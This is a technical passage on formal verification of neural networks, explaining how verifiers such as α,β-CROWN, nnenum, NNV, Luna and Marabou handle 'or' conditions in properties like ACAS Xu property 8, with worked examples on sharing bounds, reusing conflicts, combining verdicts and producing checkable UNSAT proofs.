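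Clipping with several literals at once is safe only if they belong to the same conjunctive query. Zhou and colleagues describe joint clipping for a property of the form "f₁(x) ≥ 0 and f₂(x) ≥ 0", but negating this property gives an "or" of two separate queries. Suppose the property to prove is "x ≥ 0.4 and x ≤ 0.6" for all x from 0 to 1. Joint clipping would remove every x that satisfies either condition, which is the whole interval, and the tool would report a proof even though x = 0 violates x ≥ 0.4. Each query therefore needs its own clipped copy of the box. The paper's wording is probably loose, since α,β-CROWN places the parts of such a property on its stack separately.

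Other tools use similar ideas. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier method, Contract-Simple, which shrinks an input region using a single output inequality. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the CORA team writes that its tool repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs as part of its search.

### Intersecting the output set with the unsafe region

The verifiers nnenum and NNV handle the "and" differently. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box, then check whether it intersects the *unsafe polytope*, the region where all the literals hold. This region has one flat side for each literal.

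Both tools represent the outputs with *star sets*, which express them as linear functions of variables that must satisfy linear constraints. At the start, the variables are the inputs and the constraints are the limits of the box. Linear layers change only the linear functions. At an undecided ReLU, the tool can split the set into one where the neuron is on and another where it is off, which keeps the result exact. Or it can add a variable for the neuron's output and restrict it with the lines of the relaxation, which gives a single, larger set.

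After the last layer, each literal is a linear constraint on the variables. The tool adds these constraints to the existing list, so an "and" with four literals adds only four rows to the linear program. A linear-programming solver then checks whether any values satisfy the whole list. If none do, that star set contains no counterexample. The constraints are impossible to satisfy together exactly when some non-negative combination of them gives a contradiction, so the solver in effect finds the best weights itself.

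If the solver finds a solution in an exact star set, the solution corresponds to a real input and the query is SAT. In an enlarged set, the solution may be an output that the network never produces. For the example on the box from 0 to 2, the enlarged set contains such a false solution at x = 1, where the relaxation allows both neurons to output 1/2 although both actually output 0. Splitting on the state of either neuron removes this false solution.

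NNV therefore first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries enlarged sets of increasing precision, and uses the exact method last, where it is feasible. If the property is violated, the exact method can return the complete set of counterexample inputs, while a gradient search returns individual points. However, the exact method can double the number of sets at every undecided neuron, and each set needs its own linear programs.

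This can still be competitive on small networks. In the figures Zhou and colleagues collected, nnenum proved 139 ACAS Xu problems in 213 seconds at the 2021 competition, as many as Clip-and-Verify. NNV proved 70 in 2,631 seconds at the 2024 competition. On NN4Sys, nnenum proved 22 problems and α,β-CROWN proved 194.

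## Running the queries together and combining their verdicts

Running the k conjunctive queries from an expanded property can take less than k times the work of running one, because queries over the same input box share the network and the range of every hidden neuron. Calculating those ranges is usually most of the work in a bound-propagation pass.

In an ACAS Xu network, bounding the hidden neurons takes far more work than bounding a literal at the output. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each neuron needs a lower and an upper limit before the verifier can build its relaxation. If carrying one linear expression back through one layer counts as one step, a limit takes one step in the first hidden layer and six in the last. The limits for all the hidden neurons therefore take 2 × 50 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 2,100 steps, while a literal at the output takes only 7. For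 the four queries of property 5, separate runs take 4 × 2,107 = 8,428 steps, and a single run that bounds all four literals takes 2,100 + 4 × 7 = 2,128.

This count is rough because it treats all layers as equally wide and because tools skip some of the hidden-layer work. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ bound propagator that first runs interval arithmetic and then makes the more computationally intensive backward passes only for neurons that are still undecided.

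### One matrix for all the disjuncts

The matrix that bounds the literals of one query together can also hold the literals of every other query on the same box. For property 5, with the scores in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, it is

```
1  0  0  0  -1
0  1  0  0  -1
0  0  1  0  -1
0  0  0  1  -1
```

Each row subtracts the strong-right score from a rival's. If a row's lower bound is positive, that rival never beats strong right on the box, and its query is UNSAT.

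When disjuncts contain several literals, the verifier must also record which rows belong to which disjunct. The three pruned disjuncts of property 8 have two literals each, so they need six rows. A disjunct is refuted if at least one of its rows has a positive bound, and the property holds on the box if all three disjuncts are refuted.

Luna keeps such a record, and it adds the matrix to the network as a last linear layer, which needs no relaxation. But LeCates and Wu write that verification succeeds "if any branch is satisfied", which is the right rule for an "or" in the safe condition. A VNN-LIB file for the competition contains the negated condition, so the verifier has to refute every disjunct. Anyone who builds on this description should check which of the two conditions the matrix represents.

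The number of rows can be far smaller than the number of disjuncts. Property 8's 16 unpruned disjuncts reuse the same eight literals, and the million disjuncts from ten clauses of four literals need only 40 rows.

If the verifier bounds each literal separately, it can check the ten clauses instead of the million disjuncts and get the same result. Each disjunct takes one literal from every clause, so if the bounds refute all the literals of some clause, every disjunct contains a refuted literal. If every clause still has an open literal, those literals together form an open disjunct.

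Pruning property 8 is still worthwhile, because it removes the contradictory disjunct on which such a verifier can split boxes forever.

### What sharing saves

Let S be the time for the shared work and Rᵢ the time that disjunct i still needs afterwards, for its rows, any tuning of its bounds and its own search. Then

separate runs take kS + R₁ + … + Rₖ,

a combined run takes S + R₁ + … + Rₖ,

and sharing saves (k − 1)S. How much that matters depends on the size of the Rᵢ.

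For an image classifier with 99 rival classes, some invented but plausible times show how much sharing can save. The shared work takes 5 seconds and each row takes 0.01 seconds. The first pass refutes 91 of the rivals, and the other eight need 2 seconds of tuning each. Separate runs take 495 + 1 + 16 = 512 seconds, and a combined run takes 5 + 1 + 16 = 22 seconds. If one rival also needs a 10,000-second search, the totals are 10,512 and 10,022 seconds, and sharing saves less than 5%.

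S also includes the time to start the program, which can be longer than the time spent on the mathematics. LeCates and Wu timed Luna against auto_LiRPA, the Python library that calculates bounds for α,β-CROWN. On ordinary processors, auto_LiRPA averaged 6.2 seconds per ACAS Xu problem and about 5.1 on two benchmarks with mostly smaller networks, so most of the 6.2 seconds is probably start-up. A script that restarts auto_LiRPA for each query of property 5 would take about 25 seconds, compared with little more than 6 for a single run. Luna averaged 1.4 seconds per ACAS Xu problem, so separate runs would add less time.

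Queries that arrive one at a time can also share the hidden ranges. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes an option, `interm_bounds`, that supplies ranges from an earlier calculation so that the library does not recompute them. Another option, `reference_bounds`, recomputes the ranges and keeps the tighter of the old and new values. For both options, the old ranges must come from the current query's box or one that contains it. Ranges from a smaller box may leave out some of the current query's inputs, which would make the proof invalid.

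Property 6 has two input boxes, so it needs two sets of hidden ranges, each shared by four queries. The verifier can still process both boxes in one batch on a graphics processor.

### Where the queries stop sharing

Tuning the slopes α can pull the queries apart, because the best slope for one literal may be poor for another. Take the two-neuron network from the first section, with x from −1 to 2, and let it return both f = h₁ − h₂ and h₁. Suppose the property is

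f > −0.35 and h₁ > −0.1.

The best slope for f is α = 1/3, which gives f ≥ −1/3 and proves the first part. But with this slope the bound on h₁ is also −1/3, which is too low for the second part. A slope of 0 gives h₁ ≥ 0 but lowers the bound on f to −1. No single slope proves both parts, but both can be proved by using a separate slope for each.

Separate slopes take more memory because every literal needs its own value for each undecided neuron. The hidden ranges can also depend on slopes. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid range, so ranges tuned for one literal remain correct for all the others, though they may be looser than necessary. INVPROP, by contrast, narrows ranges by assuming a query's literals, so its ranges are valid only for that query.

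According to its *Bound Options*, auto_LiRPA by default leaves the hidden ranges fixed and tunes only the final bounds. Luna tunes both to improve the sum of the output bounds. This could loosen a hidden range if that improved the sum, so Luna never accepts a range worse than the best one so far. On ACAS Xu, Luna's output ranges were about 2% narrower on average than auto_LiRPA's, and LeCates and Wu give this tuning as one reason for such differences.

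During branch and bound, one query may need the input box cut along the distance to the intruder and another along the angle, and each new piece has its own ranges for the hidden neurons. The verifier can give each query its own search tree, or use the same cuts for all the open queries and calculate these ranges once per piece.

Suppose each of property 5's four queries needs 1,000 pieces. At the step counts above, a shared tree takes 1,000 × 2,128, or about 2.1 million steps, if the same pieces suit all four queries, while separate trees take about 8.4 million. If the queries need 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 pieces, separate trees take only about 2.3 million steps, so sharing saves little at best. Sharing can also increase the work. When two queries need cuts in different inputs, a shared tree may have to combine every piece of one with every piece of the other, so two trees of 100 pieces could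 become one of 10,000.

### Batching, dropping and stopping in practice

α,β-CROWN puts the disjuncts on the same stack as the pieces of the box and, as Li and colleagues describe, removes each one once it has a proof. The property holds when the stack is empty. The stack can supply a batch with work from several queries, which helps when one query alone has too few pieces to keep the graphics processor busy.

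The settings in MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, show how this works for classifiers:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| rival labels tuned together by α-CROWN | at most 32 |
| drop labels that plain CROWN has already proved before tuning | off |
| tuning rounds before branch and bound | 100 |
| domains added to the list together before branch and bound | 1 |
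| pieces bounded in parallel | 64 |

MathWorks attributes the limit of 32 labels to GPU memory. With 99 rival labels, the tuning therefore takes four batches. If plain CROWN has already refuted 91 of them, turning on the second setting leaves eight, which fit in one batch. This setting is off by default, which is odd because a refuted label needs no tighter bound. It is probably the first setting to try for classifiers with many labels.

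The last column shows general defaults, but some problems need different settings. For instance, MathWorks notes that the number of domains added together can be as large as the number of labels.

The verifier also has to decide when to stop tuning. auto_LiRPA offers tests based on the minimum, maximum, mean or sum of the bounds, and by default uses none of them. The minimum is right for property 5, where all four rows must be positive. The maximum is right for a single conjunctive query, where one positive row is enough. Property 8 needs a mixture. Suppose its rows have these bounds:

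| Disjunct | First literal | Second literal |
|---|---|---|
| weak right | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| strong left | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| strong right | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Every disjunct has at least one positive bound, so the proof is complete. The minimum of all the bounds is −0.3, so a tool that tested the minimum would keep tuning unnecessarily. The maximum is 0.4, but it would be 0.4 even if the first two disjuncts were still open, so a tool that tested the maximum could stop too early. The right test takes the maximum within each disjunct and then the minimum of those three values, which is 0.1. Stopping too early is harmless as long as the tool checks each disjunct before it reports a proof.

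auto_LiRPA also has a threshold that restricts tuning to the domains whose bounds have not yet passed it. A domain that is already proved then takes no further time, even if others in the same batch continue.

### Reusing what Marabou learned from an earlier query

Queries can share conflicts as well as bounds. Marabou, the SMT-style verifier, searches by assuming that neurons are on or off. A *conflict* is a combination that it finds to be impossible, such as neuron 3 being on while neuron 8 is off. Marabou normally discards its conflicts at the end of a query. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store them and reuse them in later queries on the same network.

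Each new query comes with a list of earlier queries whose conflicts it may use. Marabou loads these conflicts into the SAT solver CaDiCaL. At every step of the search, after the usual bound propagation, CaDiCaL compares the current on/off assumptions with the stored conflicts. This can show that the assumptions are impossible, which closes the branch, or that they force other neurons on or off, which narrows the search.

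Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- *Finding how far an image can change before its label does.* For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds (1.35 times faster), and the number solved rose from 160 to 185.
- *Splitting the input box whenever a query times out.* For 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the average fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds (1.92 times faster), and the number solved rose from 489 to 491.
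- *Finding a small set of pixels that fixes a traffic sign's label.* The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, on the 70 of 1,000 images where conflicts could help at all.

In the docking test, the stored conflicts closed a branch or fixed a neuron fewer than two times per task on average. If they explain the whole speed-up, each use must have removed a large part of the search. The conflicts could probably prune more of the search if they were shorter. Marabou records all the assumptions on a failed branch, including some that had nothing to do with the failure, and a conflict without those would apply to more branches.

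None of these experiments splits an "or" in the output condition, but the paper's rule for safe reuse covers that case. A new query may reuse conflicts from an earlier one if both use the same network, the new query's input region lies inside the earlier region, and its set of unsafe outputs lies inside the earlier set. Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the earlier one, so a combination of neuron states that rules out all counterexamples to the earlier query also rules them out for the new one.

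For a split property, this gives:

| Conflict learned from | Safe to use for |
|---|---|
| the whole disjunction on a box | every disjunct on that box or part of it |
| one disjunct on a box | the same disjunct on part of that box |
| one disjunct on a box | not for a different disjunct in general |
| one disjunct on the left box | not for the same disjunct on a separate right box |

Breaking the third rule can make the solver miss a real violation. Take the two-neuron network again, with the requirement −1/4 < f < 3/4 for x from −1 to 2. The disjuncts are f ≤ −1/4 and f ≥ 3/4. The first is UNSAT, and Marabou could prove it by splitting on h₂. Since f is at least 0 when h₂ is off and equals 1 when h₂ is on, both branches fail, and the solver records that h₂ cannot be off and that h₂ cannot be on. If it reused these conflicts for the second disjunct, it would report UNSAT before searching,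 although f(2) = 1 is a violation.

The same would happen with any network. A finished UNSAT proof contains a conflict for every branch, so its conflicts together exclude every combination of neuron states. A sibling query that inherited all of them would therefore always be reported UNSAT.

Some conflicts do hold for all siblings. In the example, h₁ cannot be off while h₂ is on, whatever the output condition, because x cannot be both below 0 and above 1. But a stored conflict lists only neuron states, not whether the failure depended on the output condition. A query with no output condition would produce only conflicts that hold for all siblings, but every input in the box satisfies it, so an ordinary search would stop at the first input it tried and learn very few conflicts.

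A more practical procedure, based on the first rule in the table, would be to run Marabou on the whole disjunction for a short time and, if it doesn't finish, split the disjunction and pass the conflicts to each disjunct. Elsaleh and colleagues did the same with input boxes in the docking test, starting with a limit of 5 seconds and multiplying it by 1.5 after each split. It's an open question whether this would work as well for disjuncts, since a short first attempt may produce few useful conflicts.

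Their version of Marabou can also lock a set of constraints, add more for one query and then remove only those. A user could encode the network and the box once, then add and remove the literals of each disjunct in turn. This is safe because each query reuses the encoding but none of the conclusions drawn for other disjuncts.

### From k answers to one verdict

The rule for combining the answers is short:

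- If every query is UNSAT, the property holds.
- If any query is SAT, the property is violated.
- Otherwise, the verdict is unknown.

If a query times out, the tool can't prove the property, but one of the remaining queries may still find a violation, so the tool should continue running them. It must not ignore the unfinished query and report a proof because all the others were UNSAT.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, VNN-COMP 2025 awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for such a mistake. A guess therefore raised the expected score only if its chance of being right was above 150/160, or 93.75%. If a proof depends on 16 UNSAT answers, each must be at least 99.6% reliable for the proof to reach that level, assuming that errors are independent and any one makes the verdict wrong.

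Suppose three of property 5's queries are UNSAT and the one for weak right times out, so the combined verdict is unknown. Weak right is then the only advisory that could still beat strong right, so the worst remaining possibility is a turn in the correct direction that is too gentle. Engineers can learn this from a report that lists the result for each disjunct, but not from one that gives only the combined verdict.

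### Which query to run first

Query order matters when one of the queries may be SAT, because the first counterexample ends the run. If all the queries are UNSAT, order affects the total time only if results are reused between them. Tools therefore usually search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. α,β-CROWN's default attack in the MathWorks interface takes 100 gradient steps from each of 64 random starts. Li and colleagues also attack the smaller subproblems during branch and bound, where a counterexample may be easier to find.

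If the queries that remain after the attack run one after another, the best order is by the chance of SAT divided by the expected running time, highest first. Suppose query A has a 10% chance of being SAT and takes 1 second, and query B has a 50% chance and takes 20 seconds. Starting with A takes 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 seconds on average, and starting with B takes 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5. Nobody knows these chances in advance, but a near miss in the attack is a reasonable sign that a query may be SAT. A very negative lower bound is weaker evidence because the relaxation may be loose.

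The competition sets one time limit per problem, however many disjuncts the file contains. Dividing it equally between the queries is a poor choice. Suppose the limit is 100 seconds and the four queries need 5, 5, 5 and 60. Equal shares of 25 seconds leave the last query unfinished, even though the four need only 75 seconds in total. Giving each query 5 seconds first would finish the three short ones and leave 80 seconds for the last, which is enough even if it has to start again. A short first round also prevents a query that is too hard to solve within the limit from using up the time in which another could have produced a counterexample.

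### Replaying the counterexample

A SAT answer to one disjunct comes with an input, and the tool should test that input against the original property. It runs the unmodified network on the input, checks that the input lies in the original region, and evaluates the unexpanded output condition. For property 8, the input has to satisfy both original clauses. This test catches mistakes in the expansion, the matrix of literals and any layers the tool added to the network.

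VNN-COMP 2025 did much the same. Some tools omitted the network's outputs or reported incorrect ones, so Kaulen and colleagues ignored all reported outputs and recalculated them from the inputs with onnxruntime, a standard program. When two tools gave conflicting verdicts, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample.

If the replay fails, the tool has neither found a violation nor proved the disjunct UNSAT, so the query stays open and the search should continue if there is time. Replay also cannot reveal a disjunct missing from the expansion, because an UNSAT answer provides no input to test. Only a check of the expansion itself, like the one with Z3, can find that mistake.

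## Keeping the disjunction inside the solver: Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, supports *native disjunction*, meaning that it accepts an "or" as one constraint of a query and works through the alternatives during the search. Users can therefore keep ACAS Xu property 8 as a single query instead of expanding it into 16 disjuncts and combining their verdicts.

### A ReLU is already a choice between two cases

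Marabou gives each input and output its own variable, and each ReLU gets one variable for its input and one for its output. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, describes a query as three parts: linear equations between the variables, a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and the activation constraints. The first two parts form a linear program. An activation constraint such as h = ReLU(z) isn't linear, but it is a choice between two linear cases:

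(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z).

An "or" in a property can be split into cases, as a ReLU can. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve types of nonlinear constraint that Marabou supports, including "DNF", an "or" of "and"s. The paper calls a constraint *piecewise linear* if taking its cases one at a time leaves only linear constraints. All such constraints implement the same interface in Marabou's code, so the search can treat a disjunction much as it treats a ReLU.

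When Marabou chooses a case, it changes the bounds of some variables and adds no equations. For a ReLU with input z and output h, it introduces the variable a = h − z, which is never negative. The "off" case sets the upper bounds of z and h to 0, and the "on" case sets the lower bound of z and the upper bound of a to 0. Similarly, if d = y_COC − y_WR is a variable, Marabou can choose the literal y_COC ≥ y_WR by raising the lower bound of d to 0. Adding an equation would force the linear-programming solver to rebuild its whole table of equations. Wu and colleagues cut that solver's running time by more than half by avoiding this.

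### Property 8 as two constraints

The counterexample condition for property 8 is already in the right form, an "and" of two "or"s. It becomes two disjunction constraints with four alternatives each, for a total of 8 literals. In general, n clauses of w literals stay at n·w literals instead of expanding to as many as wⁿ disjuncts.

The limits in a Marabou query have the form l ≤ v ≤ u, so every > becomes ≥. As with the expanded queries, a harmless tie between clear of conflict and weak left would then count as a counterexample. The user can avoid this by leaving out the two literals that compare these scores:

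(y_COC ≥ y_WR or y_COC ≥ y_SL or y_COC ≥ y_SR) and

(y_WL ≥ y_WR or y_WL ≥ y_SL or y_WL ≥ y_SR)

This loses no violations, because in every violation some forbidden advisory scores below both allowed ones, so both shortened constraints hold. The user still has to check SAT answers for ties with a forbidden advisory.

The shortened form has six literals and nine combinations. The three pruned disjuncts from the earlier section also have six literals, two in each, and a user can pass them to Marabou as a single constraint with three alternatives. The solver then has three cases to check instead of nine, so pruning is still useful with native disjunctions.

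### The Python interface

Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example* loads a network for handwritten digits and requires each of the 784 pixels to be either 0 or 1. With a small helper function, the main part looks like this:

```
def equals(var, value):
    eq = MarabouCore.Equation(MarabouCore.Equation.EQ)
    eq.addAddend(1, var)
    eq.setScalar(value)
    return eq

for pixel in network.inputVars[0]:
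    choices = [[equals(pixel, 0)], [equals(pixel, 1)]]
    network.addDisjunctionConstraint(choices)
    network.setLowerBound(pixel, 0)
    network.setUpperBound(pixel, 1)
```

The outer list is the "or", and each inner list is an "and". The last two lines set limits that already follow from the disjunction, but setting them explicitly is sensible because bound propagation needs a finite range for every input.

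Expanding these 784 constraints would give 2⁷⁸⁴ disjuncts. The query may still be easy to solve, because it has no condition on the outputs. Any black-and-white image satisfies it, and the solver has to find only one.

Property 8 takes a few more lines. Here COC, WL, WR, SL and SR are the network's output variables:

```
def at_least(a, b):
    eq = MarabouCore.Equation(MarabouCore.Equation.GE)
    eq.addAddend(1, a)
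    eq.addAddend(-1, b)
    eq.setScalar(0)
    return eq

# two constraints with three alternatives each
for allowed in (COC, WL):
    network.addDisjunctionConstraint(
        [[at_least(allowed, other)] for other in (WR, SL, SR)])

# or, instead, one constraint with three alternatives
network.addDisjunctionConstraint(
    [[at_least(COC, other), at_least(WL, other)]
     for other in (WR, SL, SR)])
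```

Isac, one of Marabou's developers, says the online Python documentation is outdated, so some calls may need changes in the current version. Marabou also reads VNN-LIB files.

### Following one query through the search

A small network shows how the search can use the two constraints. Take the two neurons from the first section, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), with x from −1 to 2, and let the five scores be

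y_COC = h₁, y_WL = 2 − h₁, y_WR = 3/2, y_SL = 3, y_SR = 9/4 − h₂.

This network satisfies property 8 because the lower of y_COC and y_WL is always at most 1, while the other three scores are always at least 5/4. At x = 1, y_COC and y_WL both equal 1, so the four-alternative version of the constraints would produce a false counterexample there.

Marabou first simplifies the query in a preprocessing step. It adds the extra variables, repeatedly carries the limits through all the constraints, merges variables that must be equal and eliminates constants. If the limits leave a piecewise-linear constraint only one case, it becomes linear. In the example, preprocessing limits h₁ to between 0 and 2 and h₂ to between 0 and 1. The repeated passes over the limits used to be a bottleneck on some queries, and Wu and colleagues made them about 60 times faster.

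**Bounding.** Marabou then bounds the network with the same kind of linear bound propagation as CROWN. An alternative is impossible if the upper limit of its difference is below zero:

| Alternative | Difference | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_COC ≥ y_WR | h₁ − 3/2 | 1/2 | open |
| y_COC ≥ y_SL | h₁ − 3 | −1 | impossible |
| y_COC ≥ y_SR | h₁ + h₂ − 9/4 | 3/4 | open |
| y_WL ≥ y_WR | 1/2 − h₁ | 1/2 | open |
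| y_WL ≥ y_SL | −1 − h₁ | −1 | impossible |
| y_WL ≥ y_SR | −1/4 − (h₁ − h₂) | 1/12 | open |

Each constraint loses one alternative, which reduces the nine combinations to four. The last row is open only because the relaxation is loose. The first section's best lower bound on h₁ − h₂ was −1/3, which gives an upper bound of 1/12 here. The true minimum of h₁ − h₂ is 0, so the difference in that row is at most −1/4.

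The linear-programming solver looks for values that satisfy the equations and the limits. If there are none, the query is UNSAT. If it finds some, Marabou checks them against the ReLUs and the disjunctions. Values that satisfy all of these constraints are a counterexample. Suppose the solver returns x = 0, where both neurons output 0. Clear of conflict then scores 0, which is lower than the scores of all three forbidden advisories, so the first disjunction fails and the search continues.

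**Splitting.** Suppose the solver now splits on the second disjunction, which has two open alternatives:

- If y_WL ≥ y_WR, then 2 − h₁ ≥ 3/2, so h₁ is at most 1/2. Clear of conflict scores at most 1/2, which is below the lowest possible values of y_WR (3/2) and y_SR (5/4).
- If y_WL ≥ y_SR, then 2 − h₁ ≥ 5/4, so h₁ is at most 3/4, and clear of conflict again scores below both.

In each branch, the first disjunction has no alternatives left, so the branch is UNSAT. The solver therefore proves the query UNSAT after one split, without splitting on a neuron.

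Before Marabou explores the second branch of a split, it has to undo the bounds it set in the first. It stores bounds and constraint states in data structures that return to their earlier values when the search backtracks a level. Because a split changes only bounds, Marabou no longer has to save a copy of the whole tableau of equations each time.

### What an undecided "or" adds to the linear program

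Before any split, the linear program can already use two inequalities for an undecided ReLU, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, because they hold in both of its cases whatever the bounds on z. For "d₁ ≥ 0 or d₂ ≥ 0", no linear inequality holds in both cases unless d₁ and d₂ have lower bounds, because each case leaves the other variable unconstrained.

With lower limits, there is a valid inequality, but it is weak. If each dᵢ is at least −mᵢ, with mᵢ > 0, then w alternatives give

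d₁/m₁ + d₂/m₂ + … + d_w/m_w ≥ −(w − 1),

because at least one term is zero or more and none of the others is below −1. With three alternatives and a lower limit of −10 for each, the three differences must add up to at least −20. The linear-programming solver can still set all three to −6, which violates every alternative. With 99 alternatives, as in a robustness query for 100 classes, it can set them all to −9.8.

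Marabou can also pass a query to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Wu and colleagues write that this interface encodes piecewise-linear constraints either exactly or as a relaxation, and their feature table includes disjunctions. A common exact encoding adds a 0-or-1 variable for each alternative and requires at least one of these variables to be 1. Letting them take any value between 0 and 1 gives the weak inequality above again. A solver would therefore lose little by leaving an undecided disjunction out of its linear program, and it must make most of its progress by removing alternatives and splitting.

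The disjunction also contributes little to bound propagation. Marabou's default analysis works from the input box towards the outputs, so it can rule out an alternative, but it cannot use an undecided "or" on the scores to tighten the bounds on earlier neurons. An "or" on an input has a similar problem, because each variable has only one lower and one upper limit. For property 6, these limits therefore describe the enclosing box from the section on input regions, including the gap, until the solver chooses one of the two alternatives.

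### When to split on the disjunction

Marabou delays case splits. At each search state, it runs DeepSoI, a procedure that adds up how far the current values violate the piecewise-linear constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero through partly random changes. If this fails, Marabou splits on the constraint with the largest estimated effect on the total.

Wu and colleagues write that DeepSoI covers every piecewise-linear activation function Marabou supports. An "or" in a property is not an activation function, so Marabou may need a separate rule to rank it against the ReLUs, and the paper does not describe one.

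The order of the splits can matter a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of neuron states, 900 of which no input in the box can produce, and the property has three alternatives. If the solver splits on the disjunction first, it may have to rule out all 1,000 combinations in each of three branches, or 3,000 cases, roughly as separate queries would. If it splits on the neurons first, it rules out the 900 impossible combinations once and tries the three alternatives only for the other 100, for a total of 1,200 cases.

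Splitting on the disjunction first is better when an alternative strongly restricts the network. In the small example above, either alternative of the second disjunction limited h₁ enough to finish the proof. A solver that split on the neurons first would have done unnecessary work.

In its split-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides a query among parallel workers, either by cutting input ranges or by splitting on piecewise-linear constraints. By default, it cuts input ranges when the network has ten inputs or fewer. ACAS Xu has five, so each worker gets a smaller input box with both disjunctions of property 8 intact. The tighter bounds on that box may rule out some of the alternatives in those disjunctions.

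### A search that visits almost every combination

A short query can still take an exponential search. Take ten inputs between 0 and 1, require each to be 0 or 1 as in the official example, and let the network compute

y = |x₁ − 1/2| + |x₂ − 1/2| + … + |x₁₀ − 1/2|.

Two ReLUs can encode each absolute value. If the counterexample condition is y ≤ 4.9, the query is UNSAT because every input of zeros and ones gives exactly 5.

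Suppose the solver has chosen values for eight of the inputs. Setting the other two to 1/2 gives y = 4, which satisfies the output condition. The network actually produces this output, so no tighter relaxation could close the branch. The output condition doesn't rule out 0 or 1 for either remaining input, since one can take either value if the other stays near the middle.

The solver must make nine choices before the condition forces the last input to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes both of that input's alternatives. The search therefore has at least 2⁹ = 512 branches, and 1,024 if the solver makes the tenth choice too. Learned conflicts would help little, because each would have to involve at least nine of the ten inputs.

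Expanding the query first would be no better, since it gives 1,024 conjunctive queries. A solver could finish quickly by trying both alternatives for one input, deriving that |x₁ − 1/2| is 1/2 in either case, and recording that as a fact. Doing the same for the other nine inputs would establish y = 5 after only 20 trials.

### Proofs of UNSAT

Marabou can produce a proof of an UNSAT answer for a separate program to check. The proof is a tree with a node for each case split. Each leaf contains multipliers that combine the linear equations into a single equation that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy.

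Wu and colleagues list disjunctions as supported in proof production, but their ACAS Xu test probably didn't use this feature. Marabou produced proofs for 113 of the test's 180 problems. Checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks would give exactly 180 problems, and the negation of each property is a single conjunctive query.

Marabou's own checker is ordinary C++ code and could contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents another checker, written in a language that is also a theorem prover. They proved that if this checker accepts a query's proof tree, the query is UNSAT. The new checker certified all 456 proofs in their test, but took four to five times as long as Marabou took to solve the queries.

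This verified checker doesn't cover disjunctions. It accepts only two kinds of split, one on a ReLU and one on a single variable at a fixed value. Both have exactly two branches, so a disjunction with three alternatives fits neither.

Imitating the disjunction with single-variable splits doesn't work either. The tree could first separate d₁ ≥ 0 from d₁ ≤ 0, then split the second branch on d₂ and again on d₃. In the last branch, all three differences are zero or less. The disjunction excludes this branch except where a difference is exactly zero, but the checker has no record of the disjunction. It can rule out the branch only if the equations and bounds alone are contradictory, and they may not be.

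Anyone who needs a proof from the verified checker therefore has to split the property into conjunctive queries, obtain a proof for each, and check separately that the split is correct.

*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a newer verifier, combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and produces proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. It doesn't support disjunction natively yet either, so for a benchmark of handwritten digits, the researchers split each robustness property into nine queries, one for each wrong digit.

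Their results count these queries rather than whole properties. On a single core, Picid found 212 of the 540 queries UNSAT and 30 SAT. The queries come from 60 properties, and proving a property requires all nine of its queries to be UNSAT. The 212 UNSAT answers can therefore prove at most 23 properties, and fewer if some belong to properties that also have a SAT or unsolved query.

An output disjunction would fit Picid's design, in which CaDiCaL already has a true-or-false variable for the state of each ReLU. Each alternative in the disjunction could also have a variable, with a clause requiring at least one of them to be true. For the shortened form of property 8, this would add six variables and two clauses.

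Proof production also limits parallel runs. As of July 2026, Isac lists Marabou's proof mode as incompatible with split-and-conquer. Picid supports both together and combines the workers' proofs into one.

### NeuralSAT's search over neuron states

NeuralSAT also uses the search methods of SMT solvers, but it does much of its bound calculation on graphics processors. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer describe a search in which each Boolean variable represents the state of one neuron. After each choice, the tool bounds the neurons' values and checks whether the outputs can still satisfy the counterexample condition. If they can't, it records a conflict and backtracks.

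In this design, an "or" on the outputs has no variable of its own, so the search does not branch on its alternatives. Either the bound calculation handles them together, as α,β-CROWN does, or the tool splits the property before the search. Duong and colleagues do not say which, but a recent change suggests that at least some alternatives stay together. Networks with around 100 outputs used to run out of time because of heavy memory use, so the latest version processes several output constraints at once and uses looser bounds that need less memory.

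The change helped most on image classifiers with many classes, whose robustness queries have the most alternatives. The number of proved properties rose from 98 to 122 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 102 to 139 on Tiny ImageNet. Looser bounds make each proof harder, so the memory limit must have been the larger obstacle.

### Front ends that split before calling Marabou

Some tools that prepare queries for Marabou don't use its disjunctions. According to Wu and colleagues, Vehicle made Marabou its default verifier because Marabou's syntax is richer and more flexible. Yet Vehicle's 2022 compiler split each "or" into separate queries, and the newer compiler apparently still does so for output conditions.

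CAISAR, a platform that translates specifications for several verifiers, once had code that split disjunctions for Marabou. Bobot, in *[Marabou] Negate the goal*, replaced that code, with the comment that "Disjunction handling in verification is not needed". After this change, CAISAR still splits the safe condition at each "and" and creates a separate task for each part. It then negates each part, which turns any "or" inside it into an "and".

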